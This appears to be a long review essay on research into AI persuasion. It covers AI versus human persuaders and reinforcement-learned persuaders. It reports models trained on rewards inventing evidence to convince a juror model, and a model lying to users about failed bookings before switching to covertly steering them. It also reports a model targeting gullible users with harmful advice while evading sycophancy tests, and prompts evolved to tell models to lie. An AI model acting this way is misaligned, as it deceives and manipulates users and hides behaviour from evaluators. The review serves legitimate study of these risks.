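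There is less evidence that models match techniques to people in new ways. Personal details made political conversations less than a point more persuasive, and o3 was poor at finding out what an uncooperative listener wanted, though very good at using that information once it had it. The details in the game determined the listener's choice, whereas age and party are poor predictors of what would change someone's mind on a particular policy. A system with much better records about people might therefore find patterns that these experiments could not.

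None of these results requires a new psychological mechanism to explain it. The closest to an exception is the gap between o3's results with people and with the program, since people were responding to something other than the bare facts. But helpfulness, a willingness to break ties in the other person's favour and ordinary reframing could explain that gap, and salespeople have long relied on all three.

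## Do AI systems out-persuade skilled humans, and what gives them the edge?

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 8 points compared with a control group may still be less persuasive than a good canvasser. Most early studies that compared models with humans used ordinary people as the persuaders, and on average they found little difference.

### From parity to a lead

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for studies up to May 2025 that directly compared how persuasive language models and humans are. Seven met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point behind humans to 2 points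 ahead. The earliest studies tended to find humans more persuasive, and adding those from 2024 and 2025 moved the average to roughly zero.

The results behind that average vary a lot, and about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. More than half of the 12 results came from single messages, such as a short text in favour of vaccination. Models seemed to do better in conversation once Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the topic, but with so few results this could easily be due to chance.

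In one of the seven studies, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Without these details, GPT-4 did about as well as a person. With them, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more were 81% higher than against a human opponent who had no details. That amounts to GPT-4 being the more persuasive opponent in

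1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

of the comparisons that were not ties. Human opponents who had the details did no better than those who didn't.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, so the experiment can't establish that the personal details gave GPT-4 its lead.

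GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. A model could evidently match ordinary people at persuasion without writing more than they did.

Another of the seven studies gave the human persuaders a financial incentive. People took an online quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a right or a wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answers, the score rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a human. When the persuader argued for wrong ones, the score fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a human.

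Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later one, while the human persuaders stayed equally effective. Most of Claude's decline came when it was arguing for wrong answers, and people who had seen through it once trusted it less afterwards. A persuader who does well in one conversation may therefore become less effective over repeated conversations with the same person.

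Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a similar contrast in a much smaller experiment. Its 33 participants pretended to be considering a change such as going vegan or buying an electric car, and they found GPT-4 more persuasive than human persuaders. GPT-4 made more arguments and used more words, but the humans were better at asking questions.

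### Champions and canvassers

None of this shows how a model would do against people who persuade for a living. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Three measured opinions and the fourth measured donations. Together they included 18,978 conversations, 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders.

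In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. A website then matched them at random with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation that typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All had instructions to lead with facts, the strategy that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

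The researchers sought strong human opponents for the AI. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed over 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

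| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
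| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The four best performers in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how they compared with the AI. The debaters chose the ten policies by voting for those they expected to argue best.

In the estimates behind the first four rows, AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 points. The debaters had nearly two thirds of that effect, and ordinary people a little over a third. Selecting persuaders by tournament helped, since the winners were one and a half times as persuasive as a random sample of the same kind of worker. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners despite their experience, perhaps because much of their skill lies in voice and manner, which they can't use when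 typing.

To check whether a few exceptional people had beaten the AI, the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, counting coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same analysis. But each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure individual talent well. To allow for this, the method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which also understates the effect of anyone who really is exceptional. When the researchers removed this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone could have produced.

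The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed, though they also had more room to shift toward the position being argued. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which fits with the AI's advantage coming partly from telling people things they didn't know. The human persuaders were no less effective in their later conversations than in their first, so tiredness doesn't explain the gap.

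### Donations to Save the Children

People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After talking to one of the firm's canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

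Compared with the control group, listeners gave 17.2p more after talking to Claude and 6.4p more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's effect was nearly three times as large, but this ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 0 to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference is more certain, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

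This time, Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, not simply supply facts about the cause. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had found that giving people facts about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but the least effective way to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition. How much people felt they had learned strongly predicted whether they changed their minds (a correlation of 0.85) but not whether they acted (−0.16). So an explanation of the AI's edge in changing opinions may not apply to donations.

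The listeners also rated the persuaders on seven ways of encouraging donations. Claude had instructions to use only one of them, but it scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest lead, 15 points, was on helping people plan how they would act, and the next largest was on building from small commitments to larger ones.

This could mean that Claude added techniques on its own. But people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it more highly, and these listeners also found Claude more empathetic and better company than the canvassers. Reading the transcripts would show more reliably which techniques it used. Even if the ratings are accurate, all seven methods came from earlier research.

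### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners to answer the questions again, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the later ones. Opinion changes had faded substantially, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The listeners who had been asked to donate received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

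This follow-up was not part of the original plan, and some people will have ignored the invitation. It is also a stricter test of the donation experiment than a charity would need, since a donation today is a success even if the donor gives nothing in the autumn. The fading matters more for opinions, because a campaign usually needs them to last until polling day. The fading is also evidence against the idea that AI had found an unusually deep way of changing minds, since its effects wore off much as human persuaders' effects did.

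### What the debaters learned from the AI

Human Go players improved by studying the programs that had beaten them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a similar chance to study the AI. In two four-hour sessions, they could talk to it, read its instructions and look through their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far the listener's opinion had shifted. At any point in a conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

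They then argued about the same policies again. They wrote about 10 more words per message (up 19%) and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation (up 54%, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6). But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement could be chance.

Compared only with the AI models in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that combines all three opinion experiments.) Coaching may have helped a little, but the experiment had no comparison group of debaters who practised for another eight hours without coaching.

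This is one of the most informative tests of whether AI persuasion techniques are new. Some of the best arguers in the world had the AI's instructions, its suggested replies and a cash incentive to copy it, so they were well placed to pick up any trick that people could learn by watching. They mostly learned to write more and cite more facts.

The debaters may still have missed something. Eight hours is short compared with the years Go players have spent studying Go programs, and people often can't identify what makes an example work. The tool showed debaters what the AI would have said, but not how much that reply would have persuaded the listener. The interval also includes a gain of 2.5 points, which would be more than half of the remaining gap.

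### An AI held to human speed

The researchers also tried weakening the AI. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and began its replies in less than a second. In a new condition, the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and was limited to an average of about 51 words.

The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit daily:

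next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the length they wanted on average, M is the average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose they wanted 51 words, and halfway through a model had averaged 60. Its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one. Its difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI was more persuasive than the best people in the study only when it could write more or faster than a person can.

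If the AI had discovered a secret technique that worked in a short message, such as an odd way of phrasing a question that made people more agreeable, it could have used it in 51 words as easily as in 294, and would probably have kept some of its lead. A technique that needed more room, such as a particular order of facts, concessions and examples spread over several paragraphs, would not have fit. The test is therefore stronger evidence against short tricks than against long ones.

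### How much do the claims explain?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of facts it presents. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Listeners rated the constrained AI as more human, but about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They rated it only 6 to 7 points lower for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to.

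Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. In a separate analysis of individual listeners' ratings, the difference between AI and humans almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes group averages, and these two experiments had only four human groups. Averages hide most of the differences between conversations. The groups also differed in many ways besides the number of claims they made. For example, a world-champion debater makes more claims than an ordinary person but is also better at choosing them and at answering objections.

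The two tests described above provide a rough check. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the debaters' increase from 3.0 claims to 4.6 should have made them

log₂(4.6 / 3.0) × 2.6 ≈ 1.6 points

more persuasive. The measured gain of 1.0 point is compatible with this. On this view, coaching did little because the debaters could add so few claims, not because they had learned the wrong lesson.

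The number of claims explains the tie between the coached debaters and the constrained AI less well. The AI still made about 12 claims to their 4.6, so at the same rate per claim it should have led by about 3.6 points. Even a lower rate, based on the gap between the debaters and the unconstrained AI, predicts a lead of about 2 points, which is above the interval's upper limit of 1.6 for the actual difference. The individual-level analysis points the same way. With the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although this could be chance.

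The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI. They may have chosen better facts or connected them more closely to what the listener had just said. Or the constrained AI may have been less persuasive because it put roughly two claims into each short message, or because people had to wait for its messages. Either way, these numbers show little sign of a superior AI technique, which should have made the AI more persuasive with the same number of facts.

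The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims. False claims apparently helped too, or at least the models that made many of them were persuasive for some related reason. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, says that the AI's method in the study "isn't some sinister magic" and that the power of facts is good news about human reasonableness. His first claim fits the evidence well, but the second depends on whether listeners weighed the facts or were just impressed by how many there were.

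### A known technique in unusual quantities

Supplying evidence is as old as any technique on the lists, and people already use the tactic of supplying too much of it. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, which summarises a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, compares the chatbots' behaviour in the 2025 experiments to the "Gish gallop". In this debating tactic, named after the American creationist Duane Gish, a speaker presents facts and statistics faster than anyone can examine them. A chatbot's text stays on the screen, though, so the user can still reread it.

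The simplest reading of the 2026 experiments is that AI used this familiar technique in quantities that people cannot match. Over six turns, the unconstrained AI would write about 1,800 words, compared with roughly 320 for a debater. A person typing at the debaters' rate would need more than 50 minutes to write that much, even without stopping to look anything up. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an interview about the research, Hackenburg likewise attributes AI's persuasiveness to the density of its information and not to psychological manipulation.

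However, these experiments could not have shown that the AI had invented a technique, because the researchers always told it which one to use. This made sense for a contest, since they wanted to give it the best strategy known at the time. The 2025 experiments included a condition in which the AI could choose its own technique.

The instruction may even have made some models less persuasive. In another comparison of recent models, prompts to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less persuasive. Without such a prompt, a GPT model might have found an approach that suited it better, though not necessarily a new one.

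Outsiders can't search most of the transcripts either. The researchers published 24 examples along with their data, but several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose policy prevents them from sharing the rest. The conversations contain personal details, and although transcripts marked with how much each listener's views changed would help people look for new techniques, they could also be used to train more persuasive models.

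The experiments also don't establish which matters: how much the AI writes, how fast it writes or how many claims it makes. All three changed together when the researchers constrained it. Having the AI write 294 words after a 92-second wait would test whether speed matters by itself. Having it write 294 words with only five claims would test whether people respond to the facts or to the amount of text.

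Other studies offer only hints. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the length of persuasive messages and found that longer ones generally worked better, but its listeners were AI models. In the quiz experiment, word count no longer clearly explained Claude's lead once the researchers took other features of its language into account, but its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" still did. Sounding certain is another old technique, and people can do it without writing quickly. That analysis was exploratory and counted words without regard to how Claude used them.

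### How fair was the contest?

Some of the gap in speed came from the rules. The website disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written replies, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for the listener. A real campaign worker could write paragraphs on the pension age in advance and paste in the right one, which would let them send long messages full of facts almost immediately. The contest doesn't show how well a champion debater would do with prepared paragraphs.

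Text also favors AI because it takes away advantages people have in person. A debater could speak far more than 54 words in 95 seconds, and a canvasser can smile at the person who opens the door. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, so switching to speech may have only a modest effect. They also note that the human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and that AI might not have the same advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

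Salvi and colleagues' participants weren't told whether they were debating a person or an AI, but they correctly identified GPT-4 about three quarters of the time. Those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. This is only a correlation, and people may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

Knowing the other party's intent seems to matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 people in Britain and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model that used the same fact-heavy strategy. It reports that the chatbot was less persuasive when people learned that it was trying to persuade them. A human canvasser might lose just as much from such a warning, so this doesn't show that AI's lead would shrink.

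The listeners were also paid to stay in the conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success in such studies has not carried over to the real world, where a persuader must first get people to listen.

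## What do models find by trial and error on simulated listeners?

In the contests with champion debaters, the researchers told the AI which technique to use. With reinforcement learning, a model instead learns by trial and error what persuades a listener. Because this takes thousands of conversations, researchers usually train models on simulated listeners.

### A prosecutor that learned to invent evidence

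In the Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues, a prosecutor model gives three speeches and is rewarded according to how much they raise a juror model's stated probability of guilt. The 1,221 trials come from court records of 1674 to 1913. Each has a numbered list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see, and the prosecutor is told to reveal evidence from the list and be honest about it. Any specific fact it states that appears neither on the list nor in the case description is made up, which can be hard to establish in an ordinary debate.

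The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. A larger Qwen model played either a "neutral" juror, which started with a belief of 0.5, or a "stubborn" one, which started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

Before training, the 4B model raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and the 8B model by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86. The juror starts at 0.1, so its average final belief was about 0.96 out of 1. An average that high means the juror ended up nearly certain of guilt in almost every trial, whether the real evidence was strong or weak.

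With the stubborn juror, the prosecutors' fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial came to include some false information, compared with 73% when the 4B model trained against the neutral juror.

In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model, acting as prosecutor, mostly used real evidence in its first speech. The juror moved from 0.1 to 0.45 but complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In its second speech, the model invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, with times to the minute, although no trial in the collection is later than 1913. In a forgery case, the 8B model added a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, all with made-up evidence numbers.

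Swindlers have long found out what a listener wants and then invented it. The technique worked unusually well here because the juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed "is always true". A juror who follows that instruction has to accept the surveillance video. A human juror would probably dismiss it, and a real court would have a defence lawyer to object.

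The prosecutor models may not always have distinguished their false claims from true ones. Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. Training had made the models more persuasive, but the longer a model had trained, the more fabrications it accepted as real evidence. The models also accepted more fabrications when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside it.

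The trained models also made things up more than the untrained ones in situations they had not trained on. This happened when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and when they played a nutritionist advising a tired patient.

### Which techniques went with success

Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror to find out what the score favoured. Some prosecutors had no advice on technique, some had to use a single technique, and some had the full list of 42, of which 31 were classed as acceptable and 11 as unacceptable. The model that played the juror also labelled the techniques.

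Some trials have better evidence and some prompts work better than others, which would distort a direct comparison. The researchers therefore adjusted final beliefs by subtracting the averages for each trial and for each combination of prompt and model. Ignoring the adjustment for prompt and model, a final belief of 0.85 counts as +0.05 in a trial where the average is 0.80, while 0.60 counts as +0.20 in a trial where the average is 0.40. They adjusted the use of each technique in the same way and then calculated how strongly the adjusted values were correlated.

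The techniques most strongly linked to success included misrepresenting real evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing evidence. Training had also increased these three the most. But appeals to logic and anchoring were linked to success too, so honest persuasion could also earn a high score.

A prosecutor might start demanding a conviction only once the juror is nearly convinced, so the demand may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause, as with flattery in the earlier experiments.

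### New techniques or finer labels?

Wei and colleagues replaced Zeng's "exploiting weakness" with three labels that suit a courtroom. "Belief coercion" can go as far as dictating the exact probability the listener should hold. "Authority impersonation" means speaking as an official entitled to give the listener orders. "Procedural manipulation" means misstating the rules of the decision, for example by suggesting that the accused must prove their innocence.

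People already do all of this. Fraudsters pose as police officers, and judges remind juries who bears the burden of proof partly because jurors can easily forget it. The researchers don't claim that the models invented these techniques.

Finer labels can still make a model look more inventive. Wei and colleagues report that training increased the number of different unacceptable techniques per trial by more than 25%. In that count, a prosecutor that tells the juror what to believe, poses as the court and shifts the burden of proof has used three techniques. Under Zeng's original list, it would have used only one.

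The wording of some of these messages is stranger than the labels suggest. In the forgery case, the prosecutor said the probability of guilt was now 98% or higher. Human barristers don't talk like that, but this juror had to write down a probability, and the prosecutor had been told that the juror was updating its belief by a mathematical rule. Language models learn to follow instructions in the text they read, and may also copy a number they have just seen. A stated probability could therefore work on the juror more like a command than an argument.

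If so, the prosecutor had found a kind of psychological route, but one that works on a machine. People already use this route to attack chatbots by hiding instructions in web pages or e-mails. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the stated numbers themselves changed the juror's belief. A simple test would be to delete the numbers from the speeches and see whether the juror's belief fell.

### Penalties and substitutes

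The researchers tried several ways to stop the prosecutor models from using forbidden techniques. Listing the techniques in the prompt slightly reduced their use by untrained models. Fine-tuning on speeches without these techniques helped more, especially when the 4B model was trained on speeches by GPT-5.4-mini, which reduced the 4B model's use of forbidden techniques by 45%. But much of the improvement disappeared once reinforcement learning began. Some prosecutors' written reasoning identified which techniques were forbidden, but their speeches used them anyway.

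Teaching the models to recognise fabrications didn't help much either. They became almost perfect at spotting invented evidence but still used about as many forbidden techniques as before.

A direct penalty worked better. Apart from the small bonus for format, the new score was

score = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × (number of forbidden techniques used)

A prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 with the stubborn juror, so the penalty for three forbidden techniques would cancel out even a perfect result. After 200 training steps, both models used less than half as many forbidden techniques as at the start. Training reduced coercion more readily than distortion. The models' effect on the juror rose by only about 27%, whereas training without the penalty had raised the 4B model's effect by about 75%. Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's clean speeches gave the best balance, raising the 8B model's effect by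 48.5%.

The penalty also tests whether a model can invent techniques. It covers only eleven named techniques, so a prosecutor that found another could use it without being penalized. Neither model found one effective enough to make up for what it had lost. This is weak evidence that no such technique is easy to find, because the models were small and the training was short.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that found a substitute after the researchers blocked a known trick. They trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting the model had to book a restaurant, a flight or an event, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

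The researchers then had another model screen the training data and remove harmful conversations. The lies about successful bookings stopped, but the model began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether all the subtitles would be tiring. Without mentioning the error, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

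The model found this tactic without anyone designing it, but people already use the same kind of evasion. A shop assistant who can't find a coat in the right size, for example, may say that the colour wouldn't have suited the customer anyway. The tactic is hard to catch because it looks like considerate advice.

### Finding the people who can be fooled

The same experiments produced something closer to a new way of choosing whom to use a technique on. In conversations modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user from earlier conversations, and it learned to give harmful encouragement to these vulnerable users while treating the others properly.

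The researchers gave the trained model two almost identical simulated users, each a chef who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the notes about the user described him as independent, the model suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

The model used old techniques, mainly flattery and agreement. It learned when to use them from reward alone, although only one user in fifty was vulnerable. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A technique that a model uses on only a few listeners would be just as easy to miss in a study of average behaviour.

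But the researchers had put the pattern there for the model to find. They decided that the vulnerable users would reward bad advice and gave those users recognisable traits, so what the model discovered was a fact about the simulation. A simulated listener can also reveal a weakness that its designers didn't intend, but that weakness must come from the instructions or from the model that plays the part, and it may not exist in people.

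### How far a rational listener can be moved

Some researchers avoid this problem by asking how a persuader could influence a perfectly rational listener. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed a theory of this, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. In it, the persuader can't lie but can choose what information to produce, and the listener knows how the persuader made that choice.

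Suppose that 20% of a dealer's used vans are reliable, and customers will buy a van only if it has at least a 50% chance of being reliable. If the dealer gives no information, nobody buys. If the dealer reveals the truth about every van, 20% of them sell. The dealer does better with a lenient inspection that passes every reliable van and a quarter of the unreliable ones. It passes 40% of the vans (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25), and the chance that one of these is reliable is

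0.20 / 0.40 = 50%.

Customers who buy whenever the odds are even will still buy if they know exactly how lenient the inspection is, so the dealer doubles sales without lying. Businesses were choosing tests that suited them long before 2011, so the theory describes an old technique.

The theory also limits persuasion. No inspection could make rational customers more optimistic about every van. Customers think a van that passes has a 50% chance of being reliable and one that fails has no chance. Averaged over all the vans, their belief is still 20% (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0).

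The Old Bailey juror had instructions to reason in this way, yet its average belief in the defendant's guilt rose from 0.1 to about 0.96. This may be partly because 0.1 was too low a starting point for these trials, since many of the defendants were probably guilty. But a rational juror who knew that the prosecutor made up evidence would have stopped believing the prosecutor. The trained prosecutors succeeded largely because the juror wasn't rational in the way the theory requires.

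*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* applies the theory to changes of opinion. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to move a larger Llama model towards a given claim on a seven-point scale. They tested the persuader on that listener and two others. These are the average gains over three rounds of conversation for the persuader trained with one of the study's two methods.

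| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader improved with all three listeners, so it had learned more than a quirk of the one it practised on. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than the training did. Even before training, the persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved Llama by 1.27 points.

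According to the study, the trained persuader gave more information and expressed its confidence more carefully, both of which guides to public speaking commonly recommend. The 45 people in the study read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had changed its mind sensibly, but nobody tried to persuade them.

### "Emergent" techniques that were in the instructions

Some studies report that a technique emerged from training. This may mean only that the untrained model rarely used it, so it is worth checking whether the researchers had already supplied the technique.

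*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuArena, a simulation whose listeners have hidden reasons to resist. Some hold a firm belief, and others feel that their identity is under threat, dislike pressure or can't make up their minds. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol that he helped pioneer. The doctor secretly fears that the change will reopen an inquiry into two patients' complications.

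A score at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which messages helped, so Liu and colleagues also scored each turn. After every reply, they asked a copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. They didn't add these questions to the conversation. For each one, they subtracted the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes", and averaged the results to get a belief B between −1 and 1. The reward for a turn was

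(B after the turn − B before it) / 2.

In another scenario, a lab manager wanted a professor to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The manager's first two turns had almost no effect. In the third, the manager offered a concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees, which raised B from about −0.98 to 0.45, for a reward of about 0.72. The professor agreed two turns later, after the manager let him set the terms.

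Training on both the outcome and these smaller rewards for individual turns raised the share of listeners who fully accepted from 5.0% to 52.5%. The share was 35.8% when training used the outcome alone and 19.2% when it used only the turn rewards, which also made listeners more likely to accept with conditions. A model could evidently make listeners feel understood without getting them to commit.

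The trained model asked about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to practical plans and requests for a decision. Every persuader's prompt included the advice to "diagnose first" and to ask about concerns before arguing, and the model that helped to score the conversations also rewarded it for asking first. Training taught a small model to follow good advice that it had previously followed badly, although Liu and colleagues call the pattern emergent and say that the model learned it without explicit instructions about the phases of a conversation.

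Giving practical details, such as who would do what and when, was the move most strongly linked to full acceptance, with a difference of 16.4 percentage points. This may work on people too, but the simulated listeners were explicitly told that vague promises don't resolve a serious concern, so the persuader was also learning the rules of the simulation.

### Breeding instructions for debaters

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's internal settings, but another kind of search changes only its instructions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of search in debates about short texts. Two models read a text and defended different answers to a question about it, and a third model that had not read the text chose the winner.

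The search began with 35 short instructions, five in each of seven categories: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. Some gave sensible advice, such as using statistics, while others told the debater "You're god" or "Your father just died yesterday".

The instructions competed in a tournament, with each debater arguing both sides. The researchers then removed the lower-rated half of each category, and a language model wrote replacements inspired by the remaining instructions. They repeated this for 20 generations. To check whether the ratings were meaningful, they removed the highest-rated instructions in the inept category instead, and that category's ratings fell as expected.

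In one run, the rationality category led for most of the search, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The deception category had started with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". By the end, all five published examples instructed the debater to present itself as the leading authority and claim that experts overwhelmingly agreed. The search had rediscovered authority and social proof, two of Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. The judge hadn't read the text, so it had little to check such claims against.

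The ratings work like those in chess:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After 15 generations, the best deception instruction in the published example was an evolved one with a rating of 645. One of the original instructions, "You try to manipulate", was still in the competition with a rating of 628. The rating formula gives the evolved instruction only a 52% chance of beating the original. Evolution had produced much longer instructions without clearly improving on the original.

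The search did find instructions with higher ratings, averaging 544 across the categories, compared with 412 for instructions that a model wrote without any selection. The search's instructions were also about 24% more diverse, but this figure measures how much they differ from one another, not from anything people have written.

The rules also discouraged novelty, because each new instruction had to stay in its category. This suited Reedi and colleagues, who wanted to know whether training for persuasion would help models reason about unfamiliar questions. A search for new techniques would have to let instructions leave their categories and reward them for differing from known techniques as well as for winning.

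### Techniques that work on one model and not another

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven known techniques by having models argue for false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. In the main comparison, each model tried to persuade a copy of itself. The table gives the success rates for three of the techniques.

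| Technique | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| Scarcity | 42% | 46% | 69% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% |

Scarcity worked well on Llama and barely helped with the others. Repetition helped persuade Qwen and Falcon but not Llama. Some of these differences may come from how well each model carries out a technique, since the persuader changes along with the listener. Still, a search would probably favour scarcity with Llama as the listener and repetition with Qwen.

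Flattery lowered success with all the models, including GPT-4o. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with human listeners, flattery had the strongest link with success. The tasks were very different and the human result is only a correlation, but a developer who tested flattery only on models might wrongly discard it.

Ju and colleagues then trained the three smaller models to prefer messages that had succeeded over those that had failed. When the trained models could choose their own technique, success rose by less than two points for Llama and Falcon and fell by nearly four for Qwen. The training messages either used the same eleven techniques or were written without a prescribed technique, so the method was better suited to choosing among known techniques than to inventing one.

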